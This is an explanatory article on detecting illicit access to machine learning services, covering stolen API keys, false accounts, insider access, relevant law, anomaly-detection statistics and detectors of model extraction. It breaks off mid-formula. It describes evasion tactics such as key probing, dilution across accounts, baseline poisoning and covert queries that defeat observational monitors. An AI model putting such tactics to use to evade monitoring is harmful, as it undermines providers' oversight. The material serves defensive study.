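# Detecting illegal access to machine learning systems by statistics and behaviour analysis

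## What counts as illegal access, and what traces it leaves

A machine learning system is software that has learned its task from data. Examples include spam filters and large language models such as Claude and GPT, which write text and computer code. Training a large model is expensive, every query costs money to run, and the data behind the model may be confidential, so people have several reasons to access these systems without permission. Security teams look for intruders much as they do on any computer network, by recording activity, working out what is normal, and investigating what is not.

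### Four ways in

Most commercial models have a public website or API (application programming interface) through which customers send queries and receive answers. A company that the provider would refuse as a customer can sign up under a false identity. This takes little technical skill, and the company needs only a name, an email address and a payment method that the provider will accept.

A thief can instead use a real customer's key or login. An API key is a long string of characters that programs use as a password, and whoever holds it can send queries at the owner's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking when the target is a language model. Keys leak easily. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe an attacker who finds one in a public code repository and uses it to download a company's private datasets.

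Breaking into the servers that train or serve a model takes more work. In another scenario from Hawkins and Thompson, who work for IBM's X-Force Red, an employee runs a malicious program, and the attacker gains higher privileges on the company network, then moves to a machine learning engineer's workstation and copies the Google Cloud access tokens stored there. Those tokens let the attacker export every model the engineer can reach. This access is more useful to an attacker than a customer's key, which only gets a model's answers. An intruder on the training platform can take the training data and the weights (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself), or tamper with the data so that the next model learns something false.

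An employee, a contractor or a supplier's engineer can use a genuine login to reach something outside their job, such as another team's model or a customer's prompts.

In practice, attacks combine these routes. The attack on the workstation ends with stolen tokens, and from then on the cloud records would show an engineer with valid credentials downloading models, which is a normal part of an engineer's work.

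### What the law forbids

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Its broadest offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The term "protected computer" covers any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, including one abroad, whether or not it has a password, so practically every commercial model server qualifies. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain.

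Two other offences in the statute closely fit stolen model access. One is access with intent to defraud, although Congress exempted cases where the offender obtained only computer use worth $5,000 or less in a year. The other is trafficking in passwords or similar information, which would cover a trade in stolen API keys. Victims can also sue, usually if they can show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and must do so within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Loss includes the cost of responding to the intrusion and assessing the damage.

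The important phrase for insiders is "exceeds authorized access", which means using a legitimate login to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. The Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, and the Court held that this was not a CFAA offence because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, an engineer who copies a set of weights for a rival has probably not broken this statute if the engineer was allowed to open them, though trade secret law may well apply. The statute does cover an engineer who gets into a project that is closed to them.

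The international counterpart is the Budapest Convention, formally the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). Because it is a treaty, each member state has to write the offences into its own law. Article 2 requires states to criminalise intentional access to the whole or any part of a computer system "without right". A state may narrow the offence, for example to intruders who got past a security measure or had a dishonest intent. Article 6 also requires states to criminalise the sale of passwords and access codes for use in such offences, and states may not opt out of that part.

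The scope of "without right" is less certain. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), it may refer to conduct without authority, whether contractual or of another kind. The drafters also did not want to criminalise common commercial practices, and they regarded access to a system open to the public as access with right. A state could therefore treat some breaches of contract as illegal access, but the treaty does not clearly oblige it to.

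### Where broken terms and illegal access part

A provider's terms of service are a contract, so a customer who breaks them risks a closed account and a civil claim, but usually not prosecution. The legal position is harder to determine when the provider tells a particular user to stay away and the user keeps using the service.

An American case came close to that question in 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that shops on Amazon through its users' own accounts. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and later sued. In March a federal judge found strong evidence of a CFAA violation and issued an injunction, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on the meaning of "access", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit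 Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In the passages that Techdirt quotes, the judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the statute is about access by a person. They did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, and in September the court let the ruling stand. A model provider that has banned a company by letter is presumably in a stronger position than one relying on a clause in its terms, but the case does not establish how much stronger.

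Whether unauthorised distillation counts as illegal access is disputed. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and reported that the practice is widespread and not itself illegal (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict distilling their models to build competing ones. In July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, and the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique.

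Those who object to distillation describe it in different terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes false accounts opened for distillation as a violation of the company's terms and regional restrictions. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies calls such campaigns "unauthorized access", the phrase used in the CFAA. The advisory is not a court judgment, however, and the agencies tie the phrase to breaches of the terms of use.

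Much of the public argument over distillation is about copyright. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can be theft if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models. Both questions concern what a company may do with a model's outputs, whereas illegal access concerns how the company obtained them. Someone who distils a model through a stolen key has committed an access offence whatever the courts decide about distillation, while a customer who does it openly under a real name faces at most a contract claim and perhaps an intellectual property claim. A customer who uses a false name falls somewhere between, because the provider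 did grant access, but to a false identity.

Query traffic doesn't show whether access was legal. A thousand queries look the same whether or not the sender had a licence to train on the answers. A detector can flag activity worth examining, but an investigator needs the contract, the customer's identity and the list of permissions to decide whether anyone broke the law.

### The records each route leaves

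Telemetry is the general name for the records a system keeps of its own use. The service that customers see records logins, request counts, prompt text and payments, while the servers that run it record network flows and processes. A flow record gives the two addresses that exchanged data, the time and the number of bytes, but not the content. A process record gives the program that ran on a server and the user who started it.

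| Route | Records most likely to show it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| False identity at the public interface | Sign-up details, payment cards, login addresses, request counts, prompt text | Who is behind the name |
| Stolen key or login | Login times and places, client software, request counts, models requested, the bill | Whether the owner or the thief sent a given request |
| Breached server | Processes, network flows, file reads, model exports, changes to permissions | What encrypted outgoing data contained |
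| Insider or supplier | Logins, downloads, database queries, access approvals | Whether the person had a good reason |

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published a log entry from the theft of a key for Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. The entry has fields for the account and key, the time, the region, the sender's network address, the client software and its operating system, the model requested and the error returned. It does not include the prompt, because CloudTrail, Amazon's general activity log, leaves out prompts and answers. A separate invocation log stores both, along with the number of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text), but only if the customer has switched it on. Without that log, a victim can count the thief's requests but cannot see what they contained.

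Records also expire. Under Article 16 of the Budapest Convention, member states must enable their authorities to order the rapid preservation of stored data, for up to ninety days at a time. The Council of Europe explains in its commentary that investigators need data on the origin and route of a communication to trace its source, and that this data may exist only briefly.

### Signatures, anomalies and baselines

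There are two ways to search these records. The first is to look for signatures, which are fixed patterns known from earlier attacks. In the Bedrock theft, the intruders tested the key by requesting an answer with an impossible length of minus one token. If the key had no access to the model, the service would return "access denied"; if it did, the service would return a validation error. This showed the intruders that the key worked without their running a real query. Sysdig's rule for catching this checks three fields to find calls to a Bedrock model that ended in a validation error. The rule needs no history, so it works on an account's first day. But it also fires when a legitimate programmer mistypes a parameter, and it misses a thief who tests the key with a short, valid question. Someone also has to write each rule, and Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting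 misuse of training platforms.

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the classic design for anomaly detection, Dorothy Denning proposed that break-ins and other abuse would show up in a system's audit records as abnormal patterns of use. Her model keeps a profile of how each subject (such as a user) normally behaves towards each object (such as a file or a program). A profile consists of a metric, which is a quantity to measure, and a statistical model of its usual values. When a new audit record arrives, the system compares it with the matching profile, reports an anomaly if they differ too much, and updates the profile. The design doesn't depend on a particular computer or type of attack, so it carries over easily to a language model service, where the subject can be an API key, the object a model, and the metric the number of requests per day.

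The profile is now called a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal activity. An anomaly is activity that departs from the baseline by more than a set threshold. It isn't necessarily hostile, since a product launch can cause an anomaly as easily as a theft can.

What counts as abnormal depends on the baseline. Comparing an account with its own past works well for detecting stolen keys, because a thief rarely works at the owner's hours or pace. It is useless for an account that was fraudulent from the start, because hostile use is normal for that account. Such an account is better compared with its peers, such as accounts of the same age, plan or line of business. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for heavy use relative to the subscription, both of which are peer comparisons. For an insider, the peers are colleagues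 in the same job. The baseline can also be the usual activity of the whole service, because a thousand accounts with modest individual use may together change it, for instance by doubling the share of queries on one narrow subject overnight.

### A worked example

Take a key that normally makes 200 requests a day, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 40. One day it makes 900. The usual score is the distance from the average in units of the standard deviation:

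score = (900 − 200) / 40 = 17.5

With a common threshold of 3, any count above 320 requests would set off the alarm, including this one of 900. How surprising the score is depends on how the daily counts are distributed. If they followed the bell curve, a value this high would have a probability below one in 10^68. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with that average and standard deviation, guarantees only that such days make up at most 1/17.5², or about one in 306, which is roughly once a year. The same 900 requests might also be normal compared with the counts for similar keys, and too few to notice in the total for the service.

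Real usage comes in bursts, and a burst in the baseline distorts the score. Suppose the baseline consists of ten days with 140, 150, 170, 170, 190, 210, 230, 230, 250 and 260 requests. Their average is 200 and their standard deviation 40, as before. If the baseline also includes a day when the owner ran a large batch job of 3,000 requests, the average rises to about 455 and the standard deviation to about 806. The score for 900 requests then falls from 17.5 to 0.55, so the theft no longer looks unusual.

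The median, or middle value, rises only from 200 to 210. Analysts can replace the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, which is 40 requests when the batch day is included. Multiplying this by 1.48 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data and gives about 59. The score for 900 requests is then (900 − 210) / 59, or about 11.7, so the alarm still goes off, but it will also go off for the next legitimate batch job.

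Logarithms work better for a key whose traffic regularly doubles and halves, because they measure ratios instead of differences. Suppose its typical day is again 200 requests and one standard deviation is one doubling. A day with 900 requests is 4.5 times the typical day, and the base-2 logarithm of 4.5 is 2.17, so the score is 2.17. That is below the threshold, which is sensible for this customer. The alarm goes off at 1,600 requests, which is three doublings. This method still flags the steady key. Its spread of 40 around 200 is about 0.2 in natural logarithms, and 900 lies 1.5 above the typical day, so the score is about 7.5. Zero has no logarithm, so days with no requests need a small correction, usually adding one to every count.

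### Measuring how often a detector is wrong

Every threshold misses some hostile cases and flags some harmless ones. Three rates describe the result. The true positive rate is the share of hostile cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are raised by hostile cases. A case may be a single request, one key's activity over a day, or a traffic window, which is a batch of queries from one or more accounts that the detector classifies as a unit.

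Suppose a provider checks 1,000 keys on one day and thieves are using 10 of them. The detector raises 28 alarms, 8 on stolen keys and 20 on harmless ones. Its true positive rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate is 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Its precision is 8 out of 28, or about 29%, so most of the alarms concern honest customers. Lowering the threshold might catch one or both of the other stolen keys, but it would usually flag more harmless keys too.

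## Theory: what statistics can detect and where they fail

### Rare intruders and false alarms

In the example of the 1,000 keys, thieves were using one key in a hundred. At a large provider the share is probably much smaller, which makes alarms much less reliable. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them illicit, and runs a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.3%. The detector flags 99 of the illicit accounts and about 3,000 of the 999,900 honest ones. Its precision is 99 out of 3,099, or about 3%, so staff would examine about thirty honest customers for every illicit account.

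Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of all accounts that are illicit, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates:

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

When the base rate b is tiny, the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. Raising the true positive rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm, while lowering the false positive rate from 0.3% to 0.2% would remove about 1,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, there must be only 99 false alarms, the same as the number of true ones. That requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly equal to the base rate. For nine in ten alarms to be true, the false positive rate must fall to about 1 in 91,000.

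People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for a small office network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day that affect ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be true. If it caught every intrusion but its false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Based on research on operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm system once half its alarms are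 false.

He then compared these requirements with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while the best of the other detectors came close to meeting the requirements. The same arithmetic applies to current detectors, but these results are weak evidence of how current detectors perform, because the tests date from the 1990s and some used simulated traffic.

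Axelsson's scenario fits a sudden attack better than a stolen identity, and he conceded that someone posing as a legitimate user might affect many more than ten records. In the case of model access, a thief who uses a key for a month makes thousands of requests, and the provider can judge the key once, using all of them. Illicit accounts are just as rare, but the provider has more evidence about each one, which makes a very low false positive rate easier to reach.

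A provider also doesn't have to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies. In a simple version, staff investigate an account only after alarms on two separate days. If false alarms on different days were independent, only about 9 honest accounts would set off both (999,900 × 0.003²), along with 98 of the 100 illicit ones, and precision would rise from 3% to 92%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a customer with an unusual but legitimate workload is likely to set off the alarm on both days. If the same 3,000 customers did so every day, waiting would not improve precision.

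Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.3% on about 2,100 harmless traffic windows. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms.

### Diluted traffic

An intruder can make each window of queries look more normal by mixing hostile queries with ordinary ones or by spreading the hostile queries over many accounts. Liu and colleagues model such a window as a mixture in which each query is hostile with probability p and otherwise comes from normal traffic. One can use this model to calculate how much data a detector needs.

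Suppose the provider measures one quantity for every query, such as its length. Normal queries have a standard deviation of s, and hostile queries are longer by d on average. In a window of n queries:

shift in the average = p × d

noise in the average = s / √n

expected score = (p × d × √n) / s

The shift is proportional to p because only the hostile queries contribute to it. The noise falls as 1/√n because random differences between independent queries partly cancel out. If p halves, √n must double to keep the score the same, so the provider needs four times as many queries.

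Suppose hostile queries are one standard deviation longer than normal ones and make up a fraction p of all queries. With an alarm threshold of 3, an expected score of 5 gives about a 98% chance of an alarm, and reaching it takes 25/p² queries. That is 2,500 queries if 10% are hostile, 10,000 if 5% are, and 250,000 if 1% are. These totals include 250, 500 and 2,500 hostile queries respectively, so greater dilution also lets the attacker get more hostile queries answered before the alarm. If the attacker has to supply the ordinary queries, at 1% they pay for 99 of them with every hostile one. If the provider monitors the service as a whole, other customers' queries dilute the attack at no expense to the attacker.

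The results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their detector compares the meanings of whole batches of queries by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The square of this measure grows with p², while its noise falls in proportion to n, so detection should again depend on p² × n. On five pairs of hostile and normal data sets they found:

| Hostile share (p) | Queries per window (n) | p² × n | True positive rate |
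|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 15 | 93.6% |

The detection rates rise in the order the law predicts. A 5% share in a large window is much easier to detect than a 10% share in a small one. But four data points are too few to confirm the exact square.

More data stops helping once normal traffic drifts. The average query changes when schools reopen or a customer launches a product, and these changes affect the whole window, so they don't cancel out as n grows. Suppose the normal average varies from week to week by 0.05 standard deviations. Hostile queries that make up 5% of traffic and differ by one standard deviation also shift the average by 0.05. The score then cannot exceed about 1, however many queries the provider collects.

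Grouping queries better can improve detection more than collecting a larger sample. If the provider finds that twenty accounts share a payment card and puts their queries in one window, p may rise from 5% to nearly 100%, and the number of queries needed for detection falls by a factor of about 400.

### Adding up small differences over time

The steady key from the earlier example averages 200 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 40. A thief who adds 40 requests a day raises the average to 240. The usual threshold, three standard deviations above the original average, is 320 requests. If daily counts follow the bell curve, the key will exceed that on only 2.3% of days, so the alarm takes about 44 days on average.

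A daily threshold makes no use of earlier days. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, keeps a running total of the excess. In the form given in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, the upper sum is:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

Here z is the day's score in standard deviations, k is the allowance, and the sum starts at zero. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds the alarm level h. A second sum detects falls in the score the same way.

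Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5, and the stolen key makes 230, 290, 190, 270, 210, 280, 230, 200, 270 and 250 requests over ten days. On the first day z is 0.75, so the sum is 0.25. On the second day z is 2.25 and the sum rises to 2. It then goes to 1.25, 2.5, 2.25, 3.75, 4, 3.5, 4.75 and finally 5.5, which sets off the alarm on day ten. The highest daily count was 290 requests, well below 320.

Ten days is also about what one would expect, because with a rise of one standard deviation the sum grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day on average and has to reach 5. Without a theft, it falls by 0.5 a day on average but cannot go below zero, so it usually stays close to zero.

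The allowance is normally half the rise the analyst wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, traces this to the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two explanations of the data as they come in. The test divides the likelihood of a day's score z under a rise of δ by its likelihood under no rise. For bell-shaped data, the logarithm of this ratio is δ × (z − δ/2), so summing z − δ/2 adds up the evidence for a rise. A running sum with this allowance has the shortest average delay in detecting a rise of δ among all tests with the same average time between false alarms.

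JMP, which makes statistics software, published average delays for both methods. With one measurement a day they are:

| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Days to alarm, three-standard-deviation threshold | Days to alarm, CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the daily threshold and gives fewer false alarms. The daily threshold is slightly faster for a very large rise, so it makes sense to run both. A provider running both would get a false alarm on each key about every 206 days at worst.

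One false alarm per key every 465 days is too many for a large provider, because 1,000,000 keys would produce about 2,150 a day. According to a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, raising the alarm level h from 5 to 10 increases the time between false alarms from 465 days to about 70,000, which would reduce the total to about 14 a day. The average detection delay grows only from about 10 days to 20. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the approximation assumes independent, bell-shaped daily counts, while real usage is bursty and follows the working week.

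The inverse-square law from the previous section also applies to detection delay. If the analyst adjusts k and h to the rise they are looking for and keeps the false alarm rate roughly constant, halving the rise makes the delay about four times as long. A thief can therefore stay hidden for a long time, but only by taking little each day.

The baseline must also stay fixed while the sum builds up. Denning's model updates each profile as new records arrive, and Axelsson notes that an attacker can teach an anomaly detection system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. If the thief's extra 40 requests enter the average, z falls back towards zero and the sum stops growing.

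### Queries that look innocent to any efficient test

So far, a detector with enough data has been able to catch even a careful attacker, as long as the hostile queries differ from normal ones. Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker can choose queries that show no difference the detector can use.

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) begins with a biologist whose colleagues can see her experiments. She wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its behaviour without letting them learn it too, or even find out which explanations she is considering. The same mathematics describes someone who copies a model by querying it while the provider monitors the queries, and *Covert Learning* also discusses this application.

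Canetti and Karchmer call a learning method covert if it meets two conditions. The first is that, with high probability, the learner ends up with an approximation almost as good as the best one in a given class. The second is privacy, which they define through a simulator, an efficient program that receives only random examples (random inputs with their answers) and produces a fake list of queries and answers. If no efficient test can tell this list from the learner's real one, an onlooker learns nothing beyond what random examples would reveal. The guarantee holds even if the onlooker has other information about the function, as a provider does about its own model. Covert learning is only of interest for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from well-chosen queries.

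The method relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). A parity function returns whether the number of ones at certain secret positions in a string of bits is odd or even. With enough correct examples, anyone can find the positions by solving linear equations. If some of the answers are randomly wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the LPN assumption is that none exists.

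For a parity function, the learner disguises a query as follows:

1. The learner asks for the answers to a set of random inputs.
2. They secretly pick some of these inputs, add them together bit by bit (so that two ones make zero), and flip a few bits at random. The result is a mask.
3. They add the mask to the query they really want to ask, and send the sum.
4. The answer they receive is the answer to the real query plus the answer to the mask. Apart from the flipped bits, the answer to the mask is the sum of answers they already have, so they can subtract it.

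An onlooker doesn't know which inputs went into the mask and, under the LPN assumption, cannot efficiently distinguish the masked queries from random strings. The flipped bits make some recovered answers wrong, but the learner can tolerate these errors.

Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees may be of polynomial size, meaning the number of questions grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Here the learner combines many answers to its queries because it cannot decode each one separately. The proof also needs a stronger assumption, that LPN is hard even for algorithms whose running time grows almost exponentially.

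Karchmer then applied this to detection in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence tries to detect model extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops clients who are copying the model. The paper proves that, if the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. A covert learner's queries look random to every efficient test, so a defence that admits honest clients who send random queries must also admit the covert learner. A defence that could separate them could be used to break LPN. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works.

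The theorem applies only to defences that judge queries alone, not to a provider that also checks payment details, login addresses or links between accounts. It is also limited to decision trees, for which the disguised queries look like random strings of bits. Users of a language model write sentences, so a monitor would notice random bits at once. An attacker would have to hide the chosen queries in text that resembles ordinary prompts, and the proof does not show how to do this.

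Karchmer allows each bit of an honest query to have its own probability of being one, which is somewhat closer to real traffic. The result holds only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs, for example about ten out of a thousand, and the bits must still be independent, which the words of a sentence are not. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) extends covert learning to quantum data, where privacy does not depend on the hardness of a problem such as LPN. It concerns learners who access quantum computers and data remotely, so it has little bearing on current model services.

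Karchmer's paper also argues that extraction would provably fail if a defence could force every client to learn from random examples and the model were hard to learn that way. But an efficient defence can only check whether queries look random. Other tasks may be easier for the defender. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* studies how to recognise an input that activates a hidden malicious behaviour in a model, and finds that for decision trees this is easier than learning the tree.

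### Limits on other defences

Instead of relying on detection, a provider could make its answers less useful by sometimes giving wrong ones, though honest customers would receive these too. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2018) describes an extraction strategy for models that sort inputs into two classes. The strategy copes with randomly altered answers and increases the number of queries needed only by a logarithmic factor. *Model Privacy* (2025) provides a general formal framework for measuring how good attacks and defences are and how much usefulness a provider gives up for protection.

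Another option is to limit the number of answers. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control of them, derives such a cap from learning theory. To prevent anyone from copying a model to within an error of ε, except with probability δ, the owner must keep the number of answers N below

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model and c is a constant. Halving ε makes the cap four times as large, because a more accurate copy takes more examples. The formula does not supply a practical quota, since the constant is unspecified and d is hard to determine for a large language model. The cap must also apply to each attacker and not to each account, so someone with a thousand false accounts could have a thousand quotas unless the provider can connect the accounts.

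Attackers who want to fool a model often send many slightly different versions of one input. A stateful defence tries to detect this by remembering earlier queries and looking for similar ones. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds on how many attacks such a defence can detect and relates them to its false positive rate.

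### Why an anomaly is not yet an attack

Even a detector that measures unusual activity perfectly can't show what caused it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this argument in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), after noticing that operators rarely used the anomaly detectors that researchers had been publishing for years. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That would be justified only if the training data covered all normal behaviour, and network traffic is too varied for that. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

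"Outside the Closed World" (2010) called a related problem the semantic gap. A detector reports that activity is abnormal, but the operator needs to know what it means and whether it breaks the organisation's rules. Researchers also had little realistic data for testing whether their detectors could bridge this gap.

In the earlier example, a key's jump from 200 to 900 requests had a probability below one in 10^68 under the bell curve, but that number measures only how poorly the bell curve explains the jump. The analyst needs to compare theft with the other explanations, which Bayes' theorem makes possible. Suppose thieves are using 100 of 1,000,000 keys on a given day, every theft causes such a jump, and one in 1,000 of the other keys has a similar jump because of a batch job or a product launch. Theft then causes 100 jumps and legitimate use causes about 1,000, so only about 9% of the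 jumps come from theft.

More specific evidence raises the precision. If half of the thefts but only one in 100 of the honest jumps also come from a new network address with unfamiliar client software, the analyst is left with 50 thefts and 10 honest cases, a precision of 83%. Sommer and Paxson similarly advised researchers to choose a narrow target, specify which attacks they want to find, and understand why the detector's features separate those attacks from normal activity. The detector from Liu and colleagues partly follows this advice because it targets model extraction rather than misuse in general, but it calibrates its threshold on harmless traffic alone.

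Rimmer and colleagues defend the broader aim in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (2022). They revisit the foundations of anomaly detection and argue that there are still promising ways to build defences without assuming complete prior knowledge of attacks. Axelsson had already left open whether any method other than anomaly detection could catch new attacks or people using someone else's identity.

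The semantic gap may also be narrower for a stolen model key than for general network traffic, because the provider can ask the key's owner whether they sent the requests. Asking takes one message and the answer often settles the case, although it is useless if the account holder is the intruder.

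## Experiments: recognising model copying from queries

To test a detector of model extraction, researchers can train a model, copy it by a known method, and compare the copying queries with those of simulated honest users. Because they know which queries are hostile, they can measure true and false positive rates directly, which a provider can rarely do. The main weakness of this method is that the researchers have to choose the honest traffic themselves.

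### Detectors for image models

Some early detectors protected decision trees, and raised an alarm when clients' queries had explored too much of the range of possible inputs. That approach did not carry over to neural networks, so image classifiers needed other detectors. A typical attacker of the time sent the classifier a few real images and then thousands of synthetic variants, each designed to find out where the model's answer changes. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *PRADA*, noticed that such variants have unnatural spacing. Their detector, also called PRADA, examines one client at a time:

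1. When an image arrives, the model assigns it to a class, such as "stop sign". PRADA measures the distance to the client's earlier images in that class and records the smallest.
2. To save memory, it keeps the new image for later comparisons only if this distance isn't unusually small.
3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).
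4. If they fit the curve too poorly, it raises an alarm.

Distances between random points in a bounded space are roughly normal, so Juuti and colleagues expected the same of an honest client's images. Variants made with a fixed step size instead pile up at a few distances. The test uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the sorted distances, x̄ is their average, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. W is close to 1 for normal data and lower for other distributions.

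On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms on simulated honest clients and detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. The first 100 queries of each attack were real images, so PRADA detected both within 30 queries of the switch to synthetic images. But in the stronger attack, the real images alone were enough to train a copy that agreed with the original on 82.9% of test images. With 102,400 queries and no detector, agreement rose only to 97.9%.

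Detection was harder with traffic signs. Juuti and colleagues caught one attack only after making the threshold stricter, which caused many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly while approaching it. They also acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by adding three to ten times as many filler queries, or by using enough accounts.

PRADA has little to detect when the attacker sends only ordinary pictures. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares a user's queries with the model's training data. Its detector, VarDetect, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here 32) and reconstructs the image from them. These numbers are coordinates in a "latent space", where similar images lie close together. Pal and colleagues trained the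 network on the real training images and noisy versions of them, and made it place the two sets in separate regions. VarDetect raises an alarm when a user's last 100 queries lie too far from the training images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

The defence then blocked each attacker at the first alarm. On a model that classifies clothing, an attacker who used unrelated photographs got a copy with 12% accuracy, compared with 81% without the defence. An attacker who slightly altered genuine clothing images still reached 76%, down from 85%. The threshold in this test was strict enough to flag honest users who submitted unfamiliar kinds of clothing. Even so, the detector missed attackers when only 5% of their queries were hostile, but caught them at 15%.

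Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, tested PRADA against an attack that used ordinary photographs from a related collection to copy a classifier of ten kinds of object. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless queries, PRADA missed 96% of hostile ones, while their detector missed 0.03%. Their detector records the average and spread of the training images in each class, as the model represents them internally, and compares them with the same statistics for an account's latest 16 queries. It missed 2% to 6% of hostile queries when the honest users' pictures came from a different source than the training data.

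Both detectors rely on the assumption that honest queries resemble the training data more than hostile ones do. That is reasonable for a traffic-sign classifier, but a large language model's training data covers so many subjects that the comparison would probably do very little to distinguish the two.

The stateful defences from the theory section, which store past queries to detect searches for misclassified inputs, are similar to these detectors. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed one in 2019. Blacklight (2022) compares compact fingerprints of images, which is fast enough for a large service. Adaptive attackers later defeated many of these stateful defences.

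### Comparing batches of text

The detector from Liu and colleagues, which the theory section used to illustrate dilution, examines text and judges a whole traffic window at once. A sentence encoder, which is a small neural network, first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then calculates the similarity of two embeddings x and y with a function called a kernel:

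k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

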